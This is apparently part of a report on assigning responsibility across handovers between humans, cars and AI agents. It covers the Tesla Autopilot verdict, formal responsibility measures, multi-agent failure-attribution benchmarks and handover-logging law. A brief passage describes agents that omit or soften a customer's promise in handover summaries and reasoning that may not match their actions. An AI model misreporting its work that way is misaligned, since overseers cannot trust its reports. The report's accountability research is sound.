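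In August 2025 the jury set compensation at about $129 million and found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee was not a defendant, and Tesla did not have to cover the other $86 million. A German holder would have been liable for the whole harm, within the statutory limits. When a court divides compensation by fault, the victim bears the risk that someone at fault cannot pay.

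The final sum is still in dispute. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits the punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would bring the total to about $172 million. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs put the limit at three times the full compensation, well above the $200 million punitive award. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

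Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there, and that verdicts like this one will lead manufacturers to drop safety features.

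These are good arguments against requiring the car to brake for the Chevrolet, but weaker ones against the plaintiffs' complaint that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. The plaintiffs said General Motors already restricted its system, Super Cruise, to the roads it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended such limits to manufacturers in 2017. A manufacturer that fears liability could restrict where drivers can use the feature without dropping it.

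Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The design is to blame only if he would have watched the road more carefully had he not expected the car to protect him. The experts thought he would have, and the judge held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other possibility.

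The verdict partly matches the experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the human driver more than the machine when both had failed. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, but this jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and still awarded $243 million against Tesla. One verdict can't confirm or refute a psychological tendency, and the jurors had heard a full trial, while the volunteers in the experiments had read a short story. The jury had no formula for setting Tesla's share of the fault at 33 percent rather than 20 or 50, though each percentage point was worth about $1.3 million in compensation.

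## Can each controller's share be calculated?

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to assign Tesla a percentage of the fault without a formula. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for responsibility, and some suit handovers well. If the investigator knows what would have happened otherwise, these formulas measure how critical each controller's choice was to the outcome, which is different from a share of the blame even though the results look like one.

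### Degree of responsibility

The usual legal starting point is the but-for test, under which a choice caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing other facts to change first. They define a factor's degree of responsibility as

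1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this factor becomes decisive. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before one more vote can change the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has degree 1.

In a simplified version of the Austin school bus case, the car passes the bus only if a remote worker answers "No" and the car accepts the answer. A different choice at either point would have stopped the car from passing, with no other change needed, so k = 0 and each choice has degree 1. If two workers both answer "No" and either answer is enough, changing one answer makes no difference unless the other changes too, so k = 1 and each worker has degree 1/2.

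| What it took for the car to pass | Each worker | Car's acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's "No" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two workers' "No" | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both workers' "No" | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The totals differ from one because each degree measures how close one factor came to deciding the outcome alone, not its share of a fixed quantity. A worker with degree 1 is not "100 percent to blame", since that would leave no blame for the car.

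A low degree also doesn't show that a design is safe. Suppose each worker wrongly answers "No" 2 percent of the time, independently of the other. If the car needs two "No" answers to pass, it passes a loading bus in 0.04 percent of cases. If it needs only one, it does so in about 4 percent. The second design fails about a hundred times as often, yet when both workers are wrong, each one's degree is half what it would be under the first.

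The measure also doesn't account for the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another leaves 100. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and suggest weighting the factors to reflect the difference. By their own definition, though, each degree should be 1, because removing either pile would have prevented the collapse. Weighting would not distinguish the two people here, but it would give them degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 if either pile alone could have broken the porch.

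Even with the simple formula, the result depends on how the investigator describes the event. Suppose the car acted on the first worker's "No" before the second arrived. The second answer then has degree 0. The first has degree 1/2 if we must imagine the second worker not answering "No", but degree 1 if we may imagine that the second "No" arrived and somehow had no effect. Chockler and Halpern let the investigator rule out unreasonable alternatives, such as a "No" that arrives and has no effect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later definition of cause that considers which alternatives are normal, but two careful investigators could still disagree about what was normal.

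### Adding what each controller knew

An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

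In the one-worker version of the bus case, suppose the worker thought there was a 10 percent chance that the bus's signals were on and a 90 percent chance that the car would act on a "No". A "No" leads to an illegal pass only if both are true, so the worker's degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the video clearly showed flashing lights, a lawyer could argue that the worker should have been 99 percent sure the signals were on, which would raise the degree of blame to about 0.89. The formula does not determine which probability to use, and Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to consider what people knew, what they should have known, or what they learned afterwards.

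The worker's blame also falls if the worker expects the car to catch mistakes. Even the worker who should have seen the lights has a degree of blame of about 0.1 if they expect only a 10 percent chance that the car would act on a wrong answer. An employer that exaggerates the car's ability to check answers would therefore reduce its workers' blame, which seems fair to the workers.

The employer's degree of blame depends on which outcome the investigator asks about. Suppose a company knows its workers misjudge 2 percent of buses with active signals, and it expects its cars to ask about 200 such buses a year. It programs the cars to accept every answer. The chance of an illegal pass is 2 percent for any one bus, but the chance of at least one illegal pass during the year is about 98 percent. If the cars would have remained stopped without that programming, the company's degree of blame for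 the yearly outcome is about 0.98.

### When one controller's choice shapes the next

In a handover, the first controller may leave the second with few options. Suppose a car's automation turns into a lane closed for construction and hands control to a remote driver, and the car then hits a barricade. If the driver had time to stop, the automation's turn and the driver's failure to brake each have degree 1. If the handover came too late for the driver to prevent the crash, the driver has degree 0.

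Each controller's share is harder to calculate when the second controller would have acted differently if the first had made a different choice. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this with a mathematical model of several agents who act over time, each with incomplete information. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches, then poisons the other drink, and the victim dies.

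Under a standard definition of cause, the bodyguard helped cause the death by putting the antidote in the water, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had still gone into the wine. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard never had control over the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard because they don't count unnecessary changes, and changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

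Triantafyllou and colleagues also exclude decisions that an agent never faced. Suppose that Robin, the shop's chat agent, is running on model A. At ten o'clock, model A makes a customer a promise that breaks the shop's rules. If it had not, it would have made the same promise at eleven. Preventing the promise takes two changes, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives model A degree 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues give it degree 1, because an agent should not be able to reduce its responsibility by being ready to repeat its mistake.

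The result is harder to accept if a different controller would have repeated the mistake. Suppose model A would not have tried again, but model B would have made the promise in the afternoon if the customer did not already have one. Model A now has degree 1/2 under both methods. Model B has degree 0 because it did nothing wrong, so the total is only 1/2. A customer might reasonably object that model A is no less responsible for its promise because of something model B never did. But the low figure is useful to the shop's engineers because it indicates that repairing model A alone would not have prevented the promise.

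Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose averaging over every set of changes that would have altered the outcome, instead of using only the smallest sets. With equal weights, the worker and the car each get half in the simple bus case. If there are two workers and either one's answer was sufficient, each worker gets a quarter and the car gets half. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the shares may still not add up to one in other cases, so they are not always the percentages a jury needs.

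The method used to calculate responsibility can change who receives the larger share. In one simulated card game, two teammates failed to win, and the researchers found 19 minimal changes to the moves that would have led to a win. As their method took more details of those alternatives into account, the larger share of responsibility moved from one teammate to the other.

To calculate any of this, the researchers assumed they knew each player's policy and every random event, and they had to search through all the alternatives. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a selective search to make the calculation more practical. Even with a faster search, the result still depends on what each controller would have done. An engineer can estimate this by rerunning the controller if it is a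 language model, but not if it is a remote worker.

### Finding the decisive step in a record

When several language-model agents take turns on a task, the record may run to more than a hundred steps. Researchers have tried using other models to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems, for this purpose. Exactly one agent acts at each step, so these are records of traded control.

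They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction, with later steps adjusted to fit, would have turned the failure into a success. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, this is close to a factor with degree 1. A record can contain several decisive errors, but the dataset includes only the earliest. In the simplified bus case, this rule would pick the worker over the car only because the worker's answer came first. The earliest error is a sensible place to start a repair, but it is poor evidence that one controller alone was responsible.

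The best methods in the 2025 study named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing, and the right step in 14.2 percent, compared with about 12 percent. A model that read the whole record at once was best at naming the agent, while one that checked each step in order was best at finding the step.

The methods were better at identifying patterns across many failures. For one system with many recorded failures, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to repair, but it would not help a customer who wants to know which message led to her losing a refund.

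In *DoVer* (2025), a newer model, GPT-5, found the right step only about 20 percent of the time, even with numbered steps and clearer instructions. Methods designed for the task reported much higher accuracy in 2026. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3 percent accuracy for the agent and 50.0 percent for the step. *BLADE* (2026) reports 66.8 percent for the agent and 57.6 percent for the step, averaged over five sets of records. Because the tests differ, we can't use these figures to rank the two methods or to measure exactly how much the field has improved since 2025.

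Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, present a program that starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where one agent passed work to another or the same content reappeared. They tested it on Who&When and on 1,140 longer records averaging 156 steps. It located the exact step responsible more often than the ten methods they compared it with, but by only about 2 to 3 percentage points over the best rival in each main test. Its larger advantage was that it processed 66 to 90 percent less text than those rivals.

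Identifying the step that caused a failure is still harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this gap in every method it compared on Who&When. An investigator may therefore get a better answer about which controller was acting than about which instruction to correct.

### How good are the answer keys?

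An accuracy of 58 percent means that 58 percent of answers matched the labels, and the labels are uncertain. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent a total of 84 hours and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first judgments. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement between three experienced annotators before they discussed their answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.72 when naming the agent and 0.64 when naming the step.

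Some of that disagreement may be legitimate. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several valid explanations, and that tests that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are. The two-factor bus case supports this, because a model that named the car's acceptance would have found a real cause and still scored zero.

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by creating the failures themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger dataset called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping it only if the run then failed, so the inserted error is known to have turned success into failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in that dataset that can help a program guess the label without understanding the failure. In another dataset, which mixes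 inserted and natural errors, a simple program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. High scores on artificial failures may therefore be a poor guide to performance on real ones.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checks this more directly by tracking the agent's chance of success through a run and comparing the points where it drops with the steps that readers blame. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 each labeled 40 runs, and both put most of their labels on steps where the chance of success had already fallen or did not change. With so few runs and only one human, the evidence is preliminary, but it is worrying for handovers because a reader who notices a failure only after it has become unavoidable could blame the second controller for a situation the first one created.

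### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, April 2026) argues that some systems of humans and AI agents have no acceptable division of responsibility. The paper's theorem requires an acceptable division to satisfy four axioms.

1. Attributability: only agents who causally affected an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. Foreseeability: an agent's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could foresee that kind of outcome, given what it knew and did.
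3. Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share must reach some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that each AI agent's actions come from a mixture of two policies:

ω = (1 − α)π_h + απ_g

Here π_h is a policy aligned with what the human wants, π_g is the agent's own policy, based partly on private information, and α is the weight on π_g. The agent's "compound autonomy" is α multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that its supervisor cannot infer. An agent that follows its own policy 80 percent of the time, with half its beliefs hidden, has a compound autonomy of 0.4.

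The impossibility arises in feedback loops that contain both humans and AI agents. Let n be the number of agents in the smallest such loop, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop of this kind. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the agents in the smallest loop, and that none of those agents can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, each share is at most 1 − Λ, so together the shares are at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1. The two requirements conflict whenever

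Λ > 1 − 1/n

and this threshold is the Accountability Horizon. With three agents in the loop, it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

In an invented hospital example, a physician and two AI agents form a loop. The lower compound autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which all behaved as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency but does not show that the model describes any real system.

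The argument has weaknesses unrelated to handovers. Hidden beliefs do not always make an outcome hard to foresee. If an outcome happens 90 percent of the time, an observer who knows nothing about the AI's reasoning can still foresee it with a probability of 0.9.

Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a driver, alone in an ordinary car, runs a red light with a 1 percent chance of hitting someone, and hits someone. The second axiom limits the driver's share to 0.01. If nobody else affected the crash, 99 percent of the responsibility is assigned to no one, even though there is no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without such loops can always satisfy the axioms, but their argument assumes that the agents' foresight adds up to at least 1, and here it does not. Most people would reject the second axiom, because foreseeing a small risk can be enough to make someone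 fully responsible for taking it.

Completeness, the rule that shares must add up to 1, is also open to question. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can total 2 without contradiction, and courts sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm.

### Does the theorem apply to recorded turns?

Suppose a log of the school bus case shows the car's question, the worker's answer and the car's movement, in that order. The answer depends on the question, and the movement depends on the answer. No later action changes an earlier one, so the recorded actions contain no loop, and the theorem does not apply.

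An analyst could bring the loop back by drawing only two boxes, "car" and "worker", with an arrow in each direction, which makes a loop of two with a threshold of 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga draw the hospital example this way, with the physician's updates going back to the AI agent that made the diagnosis. But they assume that the agents' actions settle into a joint equilibrium within a fixed period. With a log of separate turns, an investigator can follow each action in sequence without that assumption. The log does not improve anyone's foresight, however, so an investigator who insists on the second and fourth axioms could still have responsibility left over.

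The mixture assumption also fits turn-taking badly. Over a day, Robin's replies are a mixture of a human employee's and two models', but each recorded message has one author. Averaging over the day would hide who wrote each message, which is what an investigator most needs to know. Within a single model's turn, it is unclear which part of a reply comes from a policy aligned with the human. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that this split is less natural for systems trained as a whole, and they offer a substitute based on how much of an agent's behavior the human's information can explain.

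Blended control seems to match the theorem better, because a driver and an automated system pushing on the same steering wheel respond to each other continuously, but its formula is still different. With equal weights, steering inputs of 4 degrees left and 6 degrees right blend into 1 degree right, whereas a mixture of policies would choose each input half the time. To apply the theorem to such a car, an engineer would first have to replace the mixture with this blend and then measure the automation's autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga have not yet measured autonomy for any system in use.

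## What must be recorded, and can outsiders tell who was in control?

To divide responsibility for an accident fairly, people need to know who was in control and when. Memory is a weak source for this, and outsiders have no memory of the handover. A 2017 German law requires some cars to store this information, and the law is short enough to serve as a model.

### Three events under German law

Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act applies to cars that can drive themselves but still have a driver. Under the text on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's law website, such a car must store its satellite position and the time whenever one of three things happens:

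- Control passes between the driver and the automated system.
- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The system has a technical fault.

Authorities that punish traffic offenses may ask for the data. After an accident, the car's holder must have the data sent to anyone who needs them to bring or contest a legal claim. The law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Three years may be slightly too short, because German claims usually expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose. The victim of a crash in January could still sue for most of a year after the data were deleted.

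Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the research service of the German parliament, says the data should help establish whether a late driver or a faulty system is liable. Suppose a car requests a takeover at 2:03:10, the driver takes control at 2:03:18, and the car hits a barrier two seconds later. The record would contradict a driver who claimed there was no warning, or a manufacturer that claimed the driver had been steering for a minute. The time of the crash would have to come from another source, because a crash is not one of the three recorded events.

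Drivers have their own reason to want such a record. ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, argues in its position paper *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019) that people should answer only for their own mistakes. A driver accused of an offense must therefore be able to prove that the car was driving itself or that the handover was still under way.

Section 63a does not require the car to store the reason for a handover, the software version or the driver's identity. The entry could be the same whether a driver pressed a button to take control or knocked the steering wheel by accident.

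### What other vehicle rules add

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. About 60 countries adopted it in June 2020, according to the Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat's *Stellungnahme zur Ausgestaltung des Fahrmodusspeichers nach § 63a StVG* (2021), a position paper from the German road safety council. The regulation requires the car to store data that lets an investigator reconstruct how the driver and system interacted. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, list 17 kinds of event to record, including messages to and from a remote operator.

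| What the vehicle must record | Section 63a | UN Regulation 157 | EU rules of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation switching on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request for a human to take over or help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input from a remote operator | No | No | Yes |
| Reason for the event | No | Yes | Yes, where appropriate |
| Position | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software version | No | Yes | Yes |

Records under Regulation 157 distinguish between the ways a driver can end automated driving, such as pressing the off switch, steering or braking. Such a record would have helped the driver who kept switching off his automation by tapping the brake as he entered corners. It could not have proved that he did it by reflex, but it would have shown that he braked rather than pressing the off switch.

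Timestamps may be too imprecise for the fastest handovers. Under the EU rules, each timestamp may be wrong by up to a second, so two events recorded 3 seconds apart could have been 1 to 5 seconds apart, unless the clock was wrong by the same amount both times. An error of 2 seconds is longer than the time between Autopilot switching off and the impact in *Benavides v. Tesla*. When events share a timestamp, the record must at least show their order.

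Memory is also limited. The EU rules recommend room for 2,500 timestamps, which they equate with six months of use, or about 14 a day. Suppose a robotaxi drives 190 miles a day, roughly the average for Waymo's fleet, and sends a human one question every ten miles. Timestamps for the questions and answers alone would fill that memory in about 66 days, after which new entries would overwrite the oldest.

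In a case like the school bus in Austin, these rules would give an investigator the time of the car's question, the time of the worker's answer and the software version. They don't explicitly require the car to keep the wording of the question, the answer itself or the picture on the worker's screen. The investigator could tell that a human had answered, but might not know why the answer was wrong.

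Images could fill part of that gap. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, expected them to take effect in late July (*UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Two months before the vote, the experts in charge of the data-storage requirements agreed to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Their correction to the draft appears in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents from UN vehicle meetings.

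Images help only if something triggers the recording. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, describes the challenge as choosing data that explain collisions, near misses and emergency maneuvers. A car that drives past a loading school bus in an empty lane might not be involved in any of these events, so a recorder triggered only by them might save no images.

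Regulators also disagree about what the record is for. The German parliament's researchers describe it as evidence about liability. The UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that people could use the data that way, but that this was not the primary goal, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The two purposes call for different records. The time of a handover is enough to establish who was in control, but a court deciding whether the new controller was careless also needs to know what that controller could see.

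### One field for several controllers

American crash reports contain less information about handovers. NHTSA's form has one field for the type of driver or operator, with categories for people in the vehicle and people operating it remotely. Tesla had three crashes under remote driving but used the remote category only for the one in Houston. A safety monitor was in the car in the other two, both in Austin, which may be why Tesla did not list the remote operator in that field.

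The form also has a space for a written account of the crash. Tesla withheld these accounts as confidential business information until 2026, so readers of the federal data could not tell that somebody outside the car had steered it into a fence. A company may have good reasons to keep technical details private, but they hardly apply to the fact that a human was driving.

Even if filled in honestly, that field would not show the handover before the first Austin crash. Two fields would work better, one for the controller at impact and one for when that controller took over. The second field would also help with NHTSA's crash counts, which include crashes in which a human had taken control up to 30 seconds before impact.

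Some of the most useful evidence about a handover is spoken. After the drone crash at Nogales, the pilot and the technician gave investigators different accounts of who decided to cut the link to the aircraft. A recording would have shown who spoke first, but not what the pilot understood. The NTSB called for recording all conversations, including phone calls, between drone pilots and air traffic controllers, other pilots and support staff.

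### Identifying a software agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways to make software agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A website or a customer can use an identifier to recognize the particular agent they are dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching identifiers to individual instances of a system, so that two copies of the same agent could be told apart.

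An agent's identifier does not show who controls the agent. If Robin, the online shop's chat agent, has one permanent identifier, a bank sees the same identifier whether model A, a human employee or model B requests a refund. To show who is in control, the identifier would also need to include the current controller and change at each handover.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different question, whether the agent has permission to act. It builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Applied to Robin, the method would work roughly like this:

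1. The shop's manager logs in and receives a digital token that proves who she is.
2. Robin has its own token, which identifies the agent and describes it.
3. The manager issues a third token that links the other two and sets limits, such as refunds of up to $50 until six o'clock.
4. The bank checks the digital signatures and the limits before it pays.

The bank can then trace each payment to a person who authorized it, but only if the controllers do not share credentials. If the noon employee issues a refund with Robin's token, the bank's records will attribute it to Robin. Such a token proves that the manager allowed refunds of up to $50, but not that she wanted this one.

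### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system might become dangerous or undergo a "substantial modification", and replacing its model could well count as such a modification. For most kinds of system, though, the Act does not list a handover as an event to record. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where the log must identify the people who verified each result.

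These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Driverless cars largely fall under separate vehicle rules. A chat agent that handles refunds would probably not be high-risk. The shop must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't have to say which model is replying or announce a change of model.

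Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on how to identify software agents, keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and connect those actions to a human's authorization. The request does not yet give companies a standard to meet.

### The gap while a user has control

A browser agent, which operates websites for its user, often keeps a visual record of its work. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent took regular screenshots but stopped during "watch mode", while the user was supervising them. In its 2025 launch announcement for Operator, OpenAI instead said that the pause happened during takeover, when the user types passwords or card details into the agent's browser, and that Operator would not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered.

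The pause protects the user's passwords, but it leaves a gap in the record while a human is in control. Suppose a user takes over to pay for a flight, returns control, and later finds that the ticket is for the wrong day. The agent might have chosen that date before the takeover, or the user might have changed it during the takeover. A record of the page just before and just after the takeover, with card numbers removed, would show which happened without recording what the user typed. Section 63a similarly requires a record of the time of each handover but not a video of the driver.

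Feng and colleagues also want users to be able to inspect, edit and delete an agent's memories. That helps privacy, but a memory that users can edit is poor evidence of what the agent knew earlier, so a company should keep the log separate from the memory. It also should not treat an agent's written reasoning as a record of why the agent acted, because that reasoning may not match the process that produced the action.

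### A sample log for Robin

The shop could record most of what it needs in six fields. Here is how they might look for the two handovers on the day of the cracked kettle.

| Field | Noon | 2 p.m. | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Employee 17 replaces model A | Model B replaces employee 17 | Who wrote a given message |
| Model version | A 3.2 stops | B 1.0 starts | Whether a software change explains a change in Robin's replies |
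| Authority | Refunds up to $200, epoch 12 | Refunds up to $50, epoch 13 | Whether this controller could approve the refund |
| Open commitments | Refund for kettle, message of 10:04, unpaid | Refund for kettle, message of 10:04, unpaid | Whether the new controller had notice of the promise |
| Reason for handover | Start of shift | End of shift; supplier has withdrawn model A | Whether the change was routine or a response to a mistake |
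| Acceptance | Offered 12:00, accepted 12:03 | Offered 2:00, accepted 2:01 | Whether anyone was in control in between |

If the customer complains that Robin ignored her at 12:02, the shop can see from the acceptance field that Model A had stopped and the employee had not yet started. The shop would still owe her an explanation, but it would know that the procedure was at fault rather than either controller.

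The open commitments are the hardest field to fill in well. If model A writes the entry, it may leave out the promise, just as agents often leave restrictions out of summaries, or soften "we will refund you in full" into "customer asked about a refund". The entry should point to the original message so that a manager can read what the customer read. Software could also search the day's messages for promises missing from the list, although it would miss some.

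Model B's acceptance proves that it received the list, but not that it will act on the list. If the shop makes model B restate the promise first, the shop should log the restatement too.

### Guessing the controller from behavior

Where there is no log, outsiders can sometimes infer who was in control. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tested whether humans were behind this by looking at the timing of posts. The software that ran many of the agents woke them at regular intervals, while a human who prompted an agent would interrupt the rhythm. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation,

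CV = σ/μ

where μ is the average gap between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 minutes, and another leaves gaps of 2, 95, 4, 39 and 10. The average is 30 minutes in both cases, but the CV is about 0.02 for the first account and 1.17 for the second.

None of the viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. When the site came back after a shutdown, the first accounts to return were mostly those whose timing suggested human influence, which provided a separate check. This is good evidence against the view that the episodes were spontaneous machine behavior, but it is weaker evidence about any one post. A human can write an agent's instructions in advance and let it post on schedule, and a programmer can add random delays to an agent that no human is steering.

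Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false accusations. Suppose humans steer 200 of 1,000 accounts, and a test flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 180 accounts correctly and 80 wrongly, so about three in ten flagged accounts will not be under human control. Researchers can use such a test to estimate how common human control is, but a platform should not ban an account on the result alone.

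Outsiders can also test which model is answering them. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and compared the answers with those of the models Meta had released. Of 31 services, 11 gave a different spread of answers. This does not prove that a company swapped the model, because compressing a model to save money can also change its answers. The method requires many answers and a trusted copy of the model, so Robin's customer could not use it on the two or three messages she received.

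The more consistently an agent behaves when its controller changes, the harder it is for outsiders to infer who was in control. If model B writes exactly as model A did, outsiders can learn of the change only from a record, not from the messages.

### Who is steering the robot?

Viewers of humanoid robot videos face the same problem. A remote human may be moving the robot's arms with a headset and hand controllers, which engineers call teleoperation. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small online outlet, checked ten videos by six robot makers on October 28, 2026. Figure described its robot as autonomous in three videos. One video by AGIBOT had partial labels, and five by Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had none. The outlet could not check the tenth, by 1X, because it had no captions. None of the videos indicated when a person was controlling the robot.

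The sample is small, and the outlet recorded only what the makers stated, so the sample does not show how many of the robots were under human control. A missing label can also mean different things. When *The Wall Street Journal* tested 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a human operated it from another room. Reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labeled the two scenes in its own video where the robot acted alone, so a careful viewer could infer that a person controlled it in the rest. Unitree labels some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" but did not label the launch of its newest robot, and a viewer can't safely conclude from this that a person was controlling it.

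Teleoperation has honest uses. Recordings of human operators help train the robot's software, and 1X openly offers to have a human expert guide NEO through chores it does not know. But viewers can't judge what the robot can do on its own unless they know whether a human is controlling it. People who live with the robot have another reason to care, because a remote operator may be able to see inside their home. Both groups could tell when a human was in control if the robot had a light that came on each time.

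If a human has to intervene for safety during one of Figure's robot trials, the company stops the attempt and counts it as a failure. Under this rule, its robot succeeded in 56 percent of attempts in 30 unfamiliar homes after training on videos of humans, compared with 9 percent without that training. The rule keeps a human rescue from counting as a success for the robot, but outsiders still depend on Figure to report every intervention.

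### Who keeps the record, and who can read it?

The party with the best access to a log often has the most to lose from it. Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat argues that no potential defendant should hold the data alone, even temporarily. It wants cars to send their records to an independent trustee with no commercial interest in them. ADAC makes a similar proposal and adds that a copy outside the car would survive if the owner sold the car or a crash destroyed it. If the only copy is in the car, a seller may want to reset the memory to protect their privacy, but the law requires the data to last for six months or three years.

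Engineers can make tampering easier to detect with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. The software gives each log entry, eᵢ, a code that also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody at the shop later deletes the kettle from the noon entry, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. The shop could recalculate all of them, so the chain is useful only if an outsider, such as a trustee, holds a copy of a recent code. The outsider needs only the code, not any customer's messages. However, the chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or a handover that nobody recorded.

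Handover records can also reveal private information. A list of times and positions shows where a driver has been, and images taken around a crash include bystanders who never agreed to be filmed. Lawmakers can limit this harm while keeping the record. Section 63a allows traffic authorities to obtain only the data they need for the case. Under the EU rules, when an investigator reads out automation data along with a car's crash recorder, the automation data must omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the owner, and must give timing only as seconds before the crash.

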